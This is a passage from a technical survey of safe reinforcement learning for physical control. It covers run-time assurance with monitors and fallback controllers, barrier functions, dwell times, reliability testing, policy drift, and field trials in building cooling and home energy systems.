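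Sha's article also explains why engineers shouldn't just write several complex versions of the same program and let them vote. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of seminar slides on the article, models a team whose program would work 90% of the time. If three teams each had a third of the effort, each team's program would work 73% of the time. A majority vote among the three would be right only 82% of the time, even if their faults were independent. With a perfect test for picking out a working version, the system would succeed 98% of the time. In this model, splitting the effort among several versions helps only if there is a reliable way to check them.

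The architecture itself needs some verification to show that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the monitor or the fallback, and that both run on time. In a car, for example, a neural network that freezes its computer must not also freeze the braking program.

### When the fallback has to take over

The monitor has to switch to the fallback before the system leaves the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. If it switches only when the system reaches a safety limit, it may be too late for the fallback to keep the system from crossing that limit.

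Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its fallback brakes at $B = 5$ m/s². Stopping takes $v^2/2B = 40$ m, so the recoverable set contains this speed only with gaps of at least 40 m. The monitor makes a decision every $\Delta = 0.1$ s, and the learned policy may accelerate at up to $a = 2$ m/s² in between. Before the next decision, the car could cover 2.01 m and reach 20.2 m/s, and stopping from that speed takes 40.8 m. The fallback must therefore take over once the gap falls below

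$$v\Delta+\tfrac12 a\Delta^2+\frac{(v+a\Delta)^2}{2B}\approx 42.8\text{ m}.$$

If the monitor used a 40 m threshold instead, it could leave the learned policy in control at 40.1 m. The car might then accelerate for another 0.1 s and hit the obstacle at about 5 m/s. If the brakes took a further 0.2 s to respond, the required threshold would rise to about 46.9 m.

The threshold falls if the monitor can read the proposed action instead of assuming the worst possible one. It can then let the learned policy hold the car's speed until the gap shrinks to 42 m, or brake at 5 m/s² until it shrinks to 40 m.

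The engineer has to calculate the recoverable set for the fallback that will actually run. Under the car-following formula, the car brakes gently at first and harder later, so the 40 m figure doesn't apply. For a linear controller, Foo gives a general method using a Lyapunov function $V(x) = x^\top P x$, which falls at every step under the fallback. The states with $V(x)\le c$ form an ellipsoid, and once the system is inside it, the fallback keeps it there and brings it to the target. An optimisation program finds the largest such ellipsoid that satisfies all the constraints, and the monitor switches to the fallback at its boundary.

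This ellipsoid can be much smaller than the true recoverable set, so the monitor may switch much earlier than necessary. If the constraints form a cube, the largest ellipsoid that fits inside covers 79% of it with two state variables but only 8% with six. For chemical processes, which often have no precise model, Foo notes that engineers may have to find the recoverable set by experiment.

### Shields, barrier functions and predictive filters

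Simplex replaces the learned action completely. Other safety filters change it less, but they need to know more about the system.

A shield, like the earlier one for learning from logs, permits only actions that keep the system safe according to a formal safety specification and a simplified model. If the model divides each variable into 100 intervals, it has 10,000 cells for two variables, such as speed and gap, and a trillion for six.

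A control barrier function is a function $h$ of the state that is non-negative in the safe set. The filter picks the action closest to the learned one for which $h$ falls no faster than a set rate, $\dot h\ge -kh$. For the braking car we can use $h = g - v^2/2B$, the gap left over after stopping. The condition then limits the acceleration to

$$B\Big(\frac{kh}{v}-1\Big).$$

At 20 m/s with $k=1$ per second, the car can accelerate freely when it is more than 68 m away. At 60 m it can hold its speed but not accelerate, and at 50 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. Braking therefore increases gradually, whereas Simplex would switch suddenly to braking at 5 m/s². The calculation assumes continuous control, so a filter that acts every 0.1 s needs an extra margin.

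A predictive safety filter uses a model to plan ahead, like model predictive control. Among the actions that still leave a complete plan to a safe state, it looks for the one closest to the learned policy's action. The table shows what each filter does when the car is moving at 20 m/s, 42.2 m from the obstacle, and the learned policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². The shield in this example can choose only accelerations of 2, 0, −2 or −5 m/s².

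| Method | What it needs | How it alters the action | Result (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A verified fallback and its recoverable set | Replaces it with the fallback's | −5 |
| Shield | A safety specification and a simplified model | Replaces it with a permitted action | 0 |
| Control barrier function | The dynamics and a suitable function $h$ | Makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition on $h$ | −4.5 |
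| Predictive safety filter | A model and enough time to solve for a plan | Makes the smallest change that leaves a safe plan | 0.5 |

The predictive filter interferes least, but it then leaves the car no room for error in the model.

Malaniya and colleagues describe two methods that learn the monitor from data. Recovery RL trains a network on examples of violations to estimate the probability of a future violation, and a recovery policy takes over if the estimate exceeds a threshold. SAILR replaces an action if the action's estimated future cost is sufficiently higher than the backup's. These methods can work without a model of the dynamics, but a monitor that underestimates the risk near a cliff would let the system go over it.

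### Why a safe combination can be slow

None of these filters guarantees a minimum cumulative reward. Suppose a warehouse robot is midway between two doors, each 10 m away, and moves at 1 m/s. The learned policy heads for the left door and the fallback for the right one, so either would take 10 seconds alone. The robot has room to pass a pallet near the left door, but the monitor can't confirm this and switches to the fallback when the robot is 2 m from that door. If the fallback keeps control, the robot turns round and takes 26 seconds in total. If the monitor returns control to the learned policy whenever the robot is 3 m from the left door, the robot goes back and forth between these two points forever without violating any constraint.

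The value comparisons described in the earlier section on choosing between actions would prevent this loss if their estimates were accurate. A safety monitor doesn't compare values, so the engineer has to test the return of the whole combination.

### Switching between two stable controllers

Switching between controllers can also make a system unstable, even if each controller would keep it stable on its own. Suppose a system has two errors, $x$ and $y$. Controller A changes them from $(x,y)$ to $(2y,0)$, and controller B changes them to $(0,2x)$. Either controller alone brings both errors to zero within two steps. But if the system starts at $(1,0)$ and alternates between them, beginning with B, the errors become $(0,2)$, then $(4,0)$, then $(0,8)$. After ten steps the nonzero error is 1,024.

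The standard remedy is a dwell time, a minimum time that a controller must stay in charge before the next switch. Two steps are enough in this example. In general, the dwell time must be long enough for the current controller to shrink the error by more than the switch could enlarge it.

A safety monitor can't wait for a dwell time before it switches to the fallback, but the engineer can require the fallback to keep control for a minimum time once it takes over. In the braking example, this would also stop the fallback from returning control too early. Without this minimum, if the fallback takes over just below 42.8 m and brakes for one period, the check passes again, and the learned policy could accelerate for another 0.1 s.

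A monitor that rejects any command that would take the state outside the fallback's ellipsoid also prevents the state from growing without limit, however often the monitor switches. The system may still never settle at its target.

### Dwell times for unknown dynamics

Engineers normally need to know the dynamics to calculate a dwell time. Abbaszadeh Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026), in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, estimate the dwell time from data for linear systems with several modes. One of their examples is a patient who responds differently to each treatment. The physician chooses the next treatment, and the algorithm sets the current treatment's dose and the time of the switch.

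For controllers $i$ and $j$ with Lyapunov matrices $P_i$ and $P_j$, a sufficient dwell time before switching from $i$ to $j$ is

$$\tau=\max\Big\{1,\ \frac{\ln(\rho_i\,\rho_j/\alpha)}{-\ln(1-\eta_i)}\Big\}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $P$, and $\eta_i$ is the fraction by which controller $i$ is guaranteed to reduce its Lyapunov function at each step, ignoring noise. The engineer chooses $\alpha$, the factor by which the expected squared size of the state must shrink between switches, also ignoring noise. With $\rho_i = 4$, $\rho_j = 2$, $\eta_i = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the dwell time is 13 steps.

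The engineer supplies a stabilising fallback and an initial model for each mode. When a mode begins, the algorithm uses a learned controller if it has enough data on that mode, and the fallback otherwise. It keeps the same controller until the next mode begins, adding small random variations to the commands so that it continues to learn.

Abbaszadeh Chekan and colleagues compare its cost with that of a benchmark that knows the dynamics of every mode. With $M$ modes and $n$ switches, the expected extra cost is at most of order

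$$M^{1/4}n^{3/4}+n_m,$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $n_m$ counts "malignant" switches, which go to a mode whose future cost, as measured by its matrix $P$, is higher for at least some states. If a system alternates between two modes with different matrices, at least one switch in each round trip is malignant. The second term then grows in proportion to the number of switches, so the bound doesn't show that the average extra cost per switch disappears.

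The theorem also doesn't show that the algorithm achieves a lower control cost than the fallbacks would. Its safety condition concerns the expected size of the state at each switch, so a single run could still cross a hard limit. The constants also need checking, because the regularisation constant and another constant depend on each other, and their two equations appear to have no joint solution unless the system's matrices are very small.

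### A linear-quadratic backup

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, use run-time assurance, the general name for this kind of monitoring and switching, with a linear-quadratic regulator as the backup. Their learned policy chooses both a command and how long to hold it, because longer intervals save communication and computing. The monitor predicts the angle $q$ at the end of the interval $\tau$ from a linearised model:

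$$\hat q = q+\tau\dot q+\tfrac12\tau^2\ddot q_{\text{lin}}.$$

If the predicted angle is too large, the backup's command replaces the learned one for the shortest interval.

Suppose a pendulum is 5° from upright and falling at 10° per second, and the policy proposes zero torque for 0.4 s. The predicted angle is 15°, above the limit of 8.6°, so the backup takes over for 0.05 s. With zero torque for only 0.05 s, the predicted angle would have been 5.6°, and the monitor would have allowed it.

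The theorem guarantees that the backup's Lyapunov function doesn't increase over the shortest interval if a certain matrix inequality holds. It assumes a linear system and a motor that can deliver the full command. Setting the override angle below the angle at which the motor reaches its limit doesn't ensure that the motor can deliver the full command, because the command also depends on speed. At 8.6°, the pendulum's motor reaches its limit if the pendulum is falling faster than about 7° per second.

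Haroon and colleagues prove stability for the real, nonlinear equations only within a certain distance of the target, and only for a controller that updates continuously. The table compares this distance, measured over the whole state, with the override angle in radians. It also gives the average interval between commands for the learned policy and for a classical rule that picks the longest interval its linear model allows.

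| System | Learned policy's interval | Classical rule's interval | Override angle | Proven distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.202 s | 0.15 | 0.116 |
| Cart-pole | 0.308 s | 0.212 s | 0.21 | 0.009 |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.281 s | 0.080 s | 0.17 | 0.009 |

The learned policy sent far fewer commands and completed its 50-second episodes. A regulator that sent commands at a fixed interval, about as long as the learned policy's average, failed within a few seconds on all three systems. But the learned policy controlled the systems much less precisely than the classical rule. The cart's overall deviation from its target position was about 25 times as large. If the reward had measured precision, the learned policy would have scored much worse than the controller it replaced.

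Haroon and colleagues also trained a policy with penalties for unsafe predictions and no override. Its intervals were 21–52% shorter, and the quadrotor's angle exceeded the limit in 35% of steps. They report zero such violations for their own method "by construction", but acknowledge in a remark that their theorem doesn't establish this, because the Lyapunov function can fall while one of the angles grows.

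On a three-dimensional quadrotor with 12 state variables, the matrix inequality fails. The backup is unstable at the shortest interval, 0.04 s, where some errors in the linear model grow by 19% per step, or about 77-fold in a second. In the tests, the learned policy never triggered the override. Penalty-based training with the same learning algorithm did equally well, with no violations and slightly longer intervals. A proof for continuous control doesn't show that a backup is stable at the rate at which it will run, so that needs a separate check.

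### CALF-Wrapper: keeping the fallback's ability to reach a goal

Malaniya and colleagues' CALF-Wrapper uses a learned policy to try to raise the return while keeping the fallback's ability to reach a goal region and stay there. It needs no model of the dynamics and no further training.

The method uses the learned policy's own value estimate, $\hat V$, also called the critic. It stores a record value $v^\dagger$, which starts at the estimate for the initial state. At each step:

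1. If the system is in the goal region, use the fallback.
2. Otherwise, if $\hat V(s)\ge v^\dagger+\nu$, use the learned policy and raise the record to $\hat V(s)$.
3. If that test fails, use the learned policy anyway with probability $\rho_t$, and leave the record unchanged.
4. In all remaining cases, use the fallback.

Malaniya and colleagues recommend setting the threshold $\nu$, a small positive number, to the difference between the highest and lowest rewards within the goal region. The random acceptance probability, $\rho_t = p\lambda^t$ with $\lambda<1$, decreases over time. Random acceptance prevents small fluctuations in the critic from excluding a good policy too early.

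The proof shows that the learned policy eventually stops acting. Each success in step 2 raises the record by at least $\nu$, and the critic has an upper bound, which the engineer can enforce by clipping the critic's output, so step 2 can succeed only a limited number of times. The expected number of random acceptances is also finite, at most $p/(1-\lambda)$. After the learned policy acts for the last time, the fallback brings the system to the goal.

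This argument holds even if the critic is inaccurate, but the fallback must reach the goal from every state in which the learned policy could leave the system. The formal definition allows a failure probability $\varepsilon$, but because it applies to every state, even a system that seems stuck must recover with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. In effect, the fallback must always reach the goal eventually. For example, a car's fallback cannot meet this condition if the possible states include one where the car is wrecked.

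The guarantee is also of little use for meeting a particular deadline. In the pendulum experiments, $\nu$ was 0.0155 and the critic's upper bound was 0. If the critic starts at −300, step 2 can succeed about 19,000 times, but an episode lasts only 200 steps. The theorem's bounds on the time to reach the goal allow at least one step for each possible success, so they would not guarantee reaching it within the first 19,000 steps.

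### Results for CALF-Wrapper

Malaniya and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart, steering an underwater vehicle around a contaminated zone, and steering a robot that can collect a moving treasure on its way to a goal. For each task, they tested a learned policy at three stages of training. They recommend the Guarded setting, in which random acceptance gives the learned policy about 10% of the steps. The table shows average returns over 100 trials with this setting.

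| Task | Fallback alone | Wrapped, poorly trained | Wrapped, partly trained | Wrapped, well trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −373 | −376 | −258 | −203 |
| Cart-pole | −763 | −614 | −464 | −481 |
| Underwater vehicle | −660 | −1,889 | −1,293 | −498 |
| Treasure robot | −30 | −116 | −8 | 33 |

The wrapped controller ended every trial in the goal region, but its return was sometimes far below the fallback's. Across six settings and four tasks, wrapping a poorly trained policy gave a return significantly lower than the fallback's in 15 of 24 comparisons and higher in one. With well-trained policies, the return was significantly higher in 23 of 24 comparisons. An engineer who wants to match the fallback's return therefore needs to test the wrapped controller before release.

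The wrapper can also do better than both of its parts. On the pendulum, it raised the rate at which the well-trained policy reached the goal from 77% to 100% of trials, and the average return from −341 to −203. On the cart-pole, the policy alone reached the goal in 92% of trials.

When the settings give the learned policy more control, the system can fail to reach the goal within an episode, even though the theorem still applies. In the most permissive setting, random acceptance on the pendulum could continue for an expected 1,900 steps, almost ten times the length of an episode. With the partly trained policy, the system reached the goal in only 3% of trials.

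Malaniya and colleagues also compared the wrapper with constrained training, which penalises a policy for failing to reach the goal. After full training, the constrained policies reached the goal in 99–100% of trials on every task without a fallback in operation, but the wrapped controller had a higher average return on all four tasks. Midway through training, the constrained policies had higher returns on the underwater vehicle and treasure robot tasks. Early in training, they reached the goal in 0%, 97%, 1% and 79% of trials on the four tasks. The wrapper is therefore most useful when training may not have succeeded.

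Adding noise to the critic didn't make the controller reach the goal less often, even at 200 times the threshold. On the underwater vehicle, the return fell from −560 to −658, almost exactly the fallback's return. This fits the rule, because a few high random estimates raise the record so far that later estimates rarely pass the test.

### The aircraft standard

Aviation has a standard for run-time assurance, ASTM F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft. The current edition, F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), applies more generally to aircraft systems with complex functions.

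Aircraft developers traditionally rely on design-time assurance. They assess the risk of each system or component failing and develop it to a matching standard. The new edition presents run-time assurance as an alternative for functions that developers can't assure this way, including commercial software not written to aerospace standards. It sets out an architecture, component requirements, and ways to determine the safe boundaries and the hazards the system covers.

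This exemption doesn't cover the components that provide the protection, which ASTM requires to meet the level of design assurance set by a safety assessment. Sha describes a similar division in existing aircraft, where a flight guidance system certified to a lower level sends commands to an autopilot certified to the highest level. An engineer taking this approach in the braking example could leave the neural network unverified, but would have to verify the distance sensor, the brakes and the calculation behind the 42.8 m threshold.

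## Rare failures, changed conditions and results on real equipment

An engineer who has verified the monitor and the fallback may still want to know how often the complete system fails. Running the system and counting failures works when they happen every few hundred hours, but not when they are as rare as fatal failures have to be.

### How long a test has to run

Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95% confidence that failures occur less than once in a million hours, the test must be so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would get through it only 5% of the time:

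$$T=\frac{\ln 20}{\lambda}\approx 3\text{ million hours}.$$

Running day and night, one machine would take 342 years to complete about 3 million hours without a failure, and a thousand machines would take 125 days. If one failure occurs, the required total rises to about 4.7 million hours.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that statistical tests can't establish the low failure rates that life-critical software needs. They also find that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer during debugging, still require excessive testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly finds that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability. Ashmore (2014), however, shows in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying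 Software Reliability* that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He also warns that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

The logs and trials in this field are thousands of times too small to show how often rare failures occur. The nuPlan driving data cover 1,300 hours, so even if they contained no failures, they would show only that failures occur less than once in about 430 hours. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran two three-month trials in which a learned controller was in charge on alternate days. The learned controller therefore ran for at most about 2,200 hours, which, with no failures, would show a rate below about one in 730 hours.

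The calculation also assumes that the controller stays the same. Luo and colleagues retrained theirs every day, so each version ran for at most a day. Hours without a failure in earlier versions are evidence about the training method, but a new version could contain a fault that none of the earlier ones had.

Testing the parts separately can take much less time. Suppose the monitor hands control to the fallback about once in 100 hours, and an accident happens only if the fallback then fails. The accident rate stays within one in a million hours if the fallback fails in no more than one takeover in 10,000. Showing this takes about 30,000 takeovers without a failure, or somewhat more to allow for uncertainty in the takeover rate. Staging 30,000 takeovers on a test track, one every five minutes, takes 2,500 hours. However, the staged takeovers must be as difficult as the real ones, and the monitor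 must not miss any dangers.

### Guarantees on the worst outcomes

A guarantee on the average over the worst 1% of episodes (the 1%-CVaR) is stricter than one on the mean, but it needs more data. In the earlier crash example, the fallback always returned 100, and the learned policy returned 112 normally and −1,000 in a crash. If $p$ is the probability of a crash, and $p$ is below 1%, the learned policy's 1%-CVaR is

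$$112-1112\,\frac{p}{0.01}.$$

This is at least 100 only if crashes happen in fewer than one episode in about 9,300, whereas the guarantee on the mean allowed one in 93.

Testing the 1%-CVaR instead of the mean also takes 100 times as many episodes. If the engineer knows that only these two returns are possible, about 280 episodes without a crash are enough to show that the mean is above 100. Showing that the 1%-CVaR is above 100 takes about 28,000 such episodes.

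Even the stricter guarantee would allow a fleet that runs 10,000 episodes a day to have about one crash a day. Averaging over a smaller fraction of episodes lowers the permitted crash rate but requires proportionally more test episodes. An engineer who has a maximum crash rate in mind can test for it directly with the same amount of data, without choosing a penalty for crashing.

The earlier CVaR figures for SPIBB and its competitors come from ranking whole policies by expected return, so they don't measure the risk of a bad episode.

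### When conditions drift

A release test uses past episodes, so it can pass a policy that is getting worse. Suppose the fallback returns 80 every month, and a candidate's return falls steadily from 84 to 79 over ten months. The candidate's average is 81.5, so with enough data it would pass, but if the decline continued, it would return about 78.4 the next month. Collecting more episodes from the same ten months would make the candidate more likely to pass.

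Small changes in the environment can have large effects. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, prove that if the next-state probabilities change by at most $\varepsilon_P$ between episodes (the summed absolute difference) and expected rewards by at most $\varepsilon_R$, a policy's expected return can change by up to

$$\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_P+\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}$$

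per episode. With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards of at most 1 and $\varepsilon_P=0.001$, the first term is 9.9 units, a tenth of the maximum return. They also give an example where the change is exactly this large.

Their method, SPIN, therefore assumes that each policy's *performance* follows a smooth trend. It tests a candidate in four steps:

1. Use importance weights to estimate what the candidate and the fallback would each have returned in every past episode.
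2. Fit a smooth curve to each series of estimates and extend it to a future episode.
3. Flip the signs of the curve's errors at random, add them back to the curve and fit it again. Repeat this many times to get a confidence interval for the forecast.
4. Release the candidate if the lower bound on its forecast is above the upper bound on the fallback's.

The table shows results from a simulated recommendation system in which the user's interests change with the seasons. The original policy was nearly optimal at the start. Both tests allowed a 5% probability of failure, where a failure means that the algorithm's policy was worse than the original one.

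| Speed of drift | Failures, test that ignores drift | Failures, SPIN | Average gain, test that ignores drift | Average gain, SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 19.8% | 4.7% | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 15.3% | 6.4% | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 11.9% | 6.6% | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The ordinary test failed most often when the drift was slow. Chandak and colleagues explain that fast drift makes the estimates so noisy that few candidates pass, so the original policy stays in use. Slow drift isn't obvious in the data, and it still lets candidates pass. Engineers therefore can't ignore drift just because conditions seem to change slowly.

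SPIN went slightly over its 5% limit at the two higher speeds. Its intervals become exact only as the number of episodes approaches infinity, and it reused some test data. It also needs a randomised fallback, because it relies on importance weights.

SPIN's smoothness assumption would often fail in a cooling plant. Luo and colleagues describe heat exchangers that foul slowly and recover immediately after cleaning, and temperature readings that jump when someone recalibrates a sensor. SPIN also assumes that the controller's actions don't affect the drift. A learned policy that switched equipment on and off more often could violate this assumption by wearing the equipment out faster.

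### When part of the state is hidden

If the sensors don't show whether the road is wet, a controller can partly compensate by remembering recent events, such as how strongly the car slowed when it last braked.

*Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (Simão, Suilen and Jansen, 2023) extends SPIBB to controllers with limited memory. The method treats each combination of memory and current observation as a state and runs SPIBB as before. The theorem assumes that a history of at most $k$ observations contains everything relevant to future rewards and observations.

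Under this assumption, the SPIBB bound holds with the number of possible observations replacing the number of states in the exponent. With 5 possible observations, 4 actions, a memory of two observations, and the same discount, tolerance and confidence as in the earlier 50-state example, the required threshold is about 18 million examples. Remembering a third observation raises the threshold only to about 20 million, but it increases the number of memory-observation pairs from 180 to 1,080, so the same log contains far fewer examples of each pair.

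Simão and colleagues generated 500 logs for each setting. In a maze where a memory of two observations is almost enough, SPIBB reliably beat the baseline even at a threshold of 5, and only the worst 1% of policies performed below the baseline.

Their voicemail problem violates the assumption no matter how much the controller remembers. A machine has to decide whether to save or delete a message. It can ask the user, but it may mishear the answer. When the machine remembered only the latest answer, SPIBB's policies performed worse than the baseline. Raising the threshold to 50 didn't prevent this, but adding one more observation to the memory did.

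More data made the problem worse in this case. The baseline sometimes chose at random, which can partly replace memory. For example, a machine that deletes only occasionally after hearing "delete" will usually ask again first, so one misheard answer rarely makes it delete a message. With enough data, SPIBB no longer had to copy these random choices and switched to a deterministic policy that looked better in the estimated model but was worse in reality.

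The theorem also requires the baseline to act only on what the log records. Human drivers don't meet this condition, because they brake for things the sensors miss. The log may then show hard braking followed by poor outcomes, even though the drivers braked hard because the situation was already dangerous.

### When the simulator differs from the plant

Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, compared four home energy controllers on real equipment. They built four copies of a house's electrical circuit, each with a battery, solar panels, and electric heaters that imitated household appliances and a car charger. The controllers were a set of standard rules, model predictive control, a decision tree optimised in simulation, and a reinforcement learner. Each controller moved to another circuit at 15:00 every day until every assignment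 of controllers to circuits had run twice, which took 48 days.

| Controller | Cost in simulation of the same days | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | €166.6 | €171.7 |
| Decision tree | €169.9 | €171.7 |
| Model predictive control | €157.8 | €172.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | €208.6 | €216.1 |

In simulation, model predictive control was 5% cheaper than the rules. On the real equipment, the measured difference of €1.1 was too small to rank the two, because the best possible cost for the days and houses each controller was tested on varied by €1.6. An engineer who had tested only in simulation would have replaced the rules with a more complicated controller without a measurable saving.

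About half of the gap came from mistakes in the software that ran the real controller. On one day, for instance, a meter failure left the recorded data in the wrong order, so the controller predicted sunshine at midnight and charged the car too fast. When Ruddick and colleagues added three such mistakes to the simulation, the simulated cost rose to €165. Another €2.7 of the gap came from billing, because the simulation subtracted exports from imports within each 15-minute period, while the real meters recorded them separately.

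The decision tree was trained on data from January to March, but the trial ran from April to June, when there was more solar power. In one house, it had learned to charge the battery from midnight until the afternoon, which could make sense in winter but worked poorly in the trial. Using the standard rules for that battery would have saved €10.5, enough to make the decision tree cheaper than the rules overall.

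The reinforcement learner cost 25.5% more than the other controllers. It began by imitating the rules, but the imitation accounted for only about half of the variation in their actions, so it started as a poor copy of the baseline. It then had just 12 days in each house to improve. Ruddick and colleagues cite a simulation study in which a learner took about two years to match model predictive control.

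The learner's safety layer used a method from *An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning* (Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues, 2023). Every five seconds, it changed the proposed battery and charger settings as little as possible to keep the house within its grid limit. It didn't limit costs, so the learner could keep losing money. A running budget that capped costs at 10% above those of the rules would have switched the learner off for part of the trial.

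### When the fallback fails too

The safety layer handed control to a fallback if the proposed settings were too far from any permitted ones. The fallback put the battery into its standard mode, which stores surplus solar power and uses it to supply the house. But charging the car could still exceed the grid limit, so the fallback used the safety layer again to choose the charging power. An error in the safety layer's model could therefore affect both the learned controller and its fallback.

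The model wrongly ignored reactive power, which loads the cables without doing useful work, and one house's main circuit breaker tripped. Ruddick and colleagues corrected this halfway through the trial. The batteries also behaved in ways that the manufacturers had not documented. One would not restart discharging below 10% until it had charged above that level, so the safety layer and model predictive control both overestimated the power it could deliver.

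The reinforcement learner exceeded the grid limit by a total of 594 watt-hours, the rules by 408, model predictive control by 296 and the decision tree by 27. The rules triggered the most corrections. Under them, the battery often ran flat early, then had to recharge before the daily switch while the car was also charging. Although the rules were long established, they would not have been a safe fallback, because they exceeded the limit themselves.

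Ruddick and colleagues excluded 19 days from these figures because of equipment and software failures, including both days when they lost data to the tripped main breaker. Excluding them is reasonable for comparing electricity costs, but it makes the comparison unsuitable for estimating how often a controller causes failures.

Faults shared by the learned controller and its fallback can cause most accidents. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and the fallback fails to recover from one error in 1,000. If these failures are independent, an accident happens once in a million hours. But if 5% of the dangerous errors come from a faulty distance sensor that the fallback also uses, that sensor alone causes an accident every 20,000 hours. Butler and Finelli criticise the same assumption of independence for separately written versions of a program, and tests can't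 confirm independence at the very low failure rates that matter.

Luo and colleagues' trial shows how a single sensor fault can affect the learned controller, the monitor and the fallback. The temperature sensor in one chiller read 2°F higher than the main sensor on the water supply. The learned controller allowed for this by setting the chiller to 47°F, so that the main sensor showed the permitted 45°F. This was useful if the main sensor was right. If it had been reading 2°F too low, the water would have been at 47°F. A monitor that used the main sensor would have detected no violation, and a fallback that used it would have made the same mistake as the controller.

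The fallback can also become outdated. In the braking example, the monitor switched at 42.8 m because the fallback could brake at 5 m/s². If a wet road reduces this to 4 m/s², a car that starts braking at that distance from 20 m/s hits the obstacle at about 7.6 m/s. An engineer can reduce these risks by giving the monitor its own sensors and by regularly running the fallback in current conditions, since there is little evidence that a fallback still works if it almost never runs.

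### Cooling trials with a rule-based fallback

Cooling plants provide some of the best field evidence because they already have rule-based controllers that can take over. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a system that directly controls cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards low-confidence actions, and the local controls check the chosen action against their own limits.

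Luo and colleagues adapted this approach to a university campus and to a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Ten neural networks predict the effects of up to 100,000 possible actions. The controller discards any action whose predicted temperatures or flows would break a limit once a margin is included for disagreement between the networks. From the remaining actions, it usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use plus a similar margin. In 5% of decisions it tries a promising but uncertain action.

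The table compares these trials with the reinforcement learner in the home energy trial.

| Trial | Fallback | When the fallback takes over | Length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and Gao | On-site rules | Automatic failover to a neutral state after a violation, or when operators choose | First nine months of operation | Historical performance before AI control | 12% better energy efficiency at launch, about 30% later |
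| Luo and colleagues | Rules that staff had tuned beforehand | Too large a violation, no permitted action, or a decision by the staff | Three months at each site | Alternating days, adjusted for weather and cooling load | 9% less energy on the campus, 13% less in the mixed-use building |
| Ruddick and colleagues | Standard battery mode, with a limit on car charging | Proposed settings too far from any permitted ones | 48 days, 12 in each house | Other controllers running at the same time, with daily rotation | 25.5% higher cost |

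The Google figure is the largest but rests on the weakest comparison. Weather, computing load and equipment may have differed from the historical period, and no data centre ran under the old rules at the same time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also doesn't count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it could instead be a form of predictive control. The survey bases its case for commercial cooling on Luo and colleagues' two experiments.

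Alternating the controllers daily meant that both ran in similar weather and on a similar mix of days of the week. Luo and colleagues then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. They left out the first two hours after each switch so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's result. Leaving out those hours makes the energy comparison fairer, but it also excludes any problems caused by the switch itself.

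The number of independent observations is closer to the number of days than to the number of hours. If daily energy use still varied by 15% after the adjustments, 45 days under each controller would give the difference a standard error of about 3.2%, well below the savings of 9% and 13%. However, both trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the savings were smaller when the weather was hot and the load was high. A cooling failure would probably also do the most harm in those conditions.

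The trials also confirmed that it is hard to learn from a deterministic fallback's log. The old rules had produced about ten times as much data as the learned controller, but many of their settings never changed. Networks trained on this log predicted energy use well but ignored the actions, so they were useless for choosing between actions. Luo and colleagues had to select the inputs by hand and train on data the learned controller gathered while exploring the real plant.

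Ruddick and colleagues list several other building trials. Over three months, one learned controller reduced an office building's heating demand by 16.6% to 18.2% compared with rule-based control. Another cut costs by up to 39.6% in a three-week test at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Both trained in a simulator calibrated with real data before they controlled a real building. In a four-week trial with eight homes, a conventional controller overrode any learned action that would have made a home uncomfortable.

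### Measured and proved improvement

Measurements showed that the learned cooling controllers used less energy than the rules, but no theorem guaranteed this in advance. The controller checked each command before sending it, so Luo and colleagues could guarantee that commands stayed within their permitted ranges, but only that. For 24 limits on measured quantities such as water temperature, the guarantee depended on correct predictions. In practice, the learned controller stayed within these limits about as often as the rules did.

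The theorems in the earlier sections give a guarantee in advance, but with realistic amounts of data it is often too weak to be useful. For a cooling plant, a comparison of measurements from alternate days gives much stronger evidence of an energy saving than a bound that allows a loss larger than the entire range of returns. The road tests of confidence-aware driving also provide measurements.

A measured improvement applies to the equipment and conditions of the trial, so an engineer may want to keep measuring after release. Running the old rules on one randomly chosen day in ten would give up about a tenth of the savings. A year of this would measure the difference between the two controllers with a standard error of about 2.6%, assuming the same 15% daily variation. It would also show whether the learned controller's advantage is shrinking and regularly test the fallback on the plant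 in its current condition.
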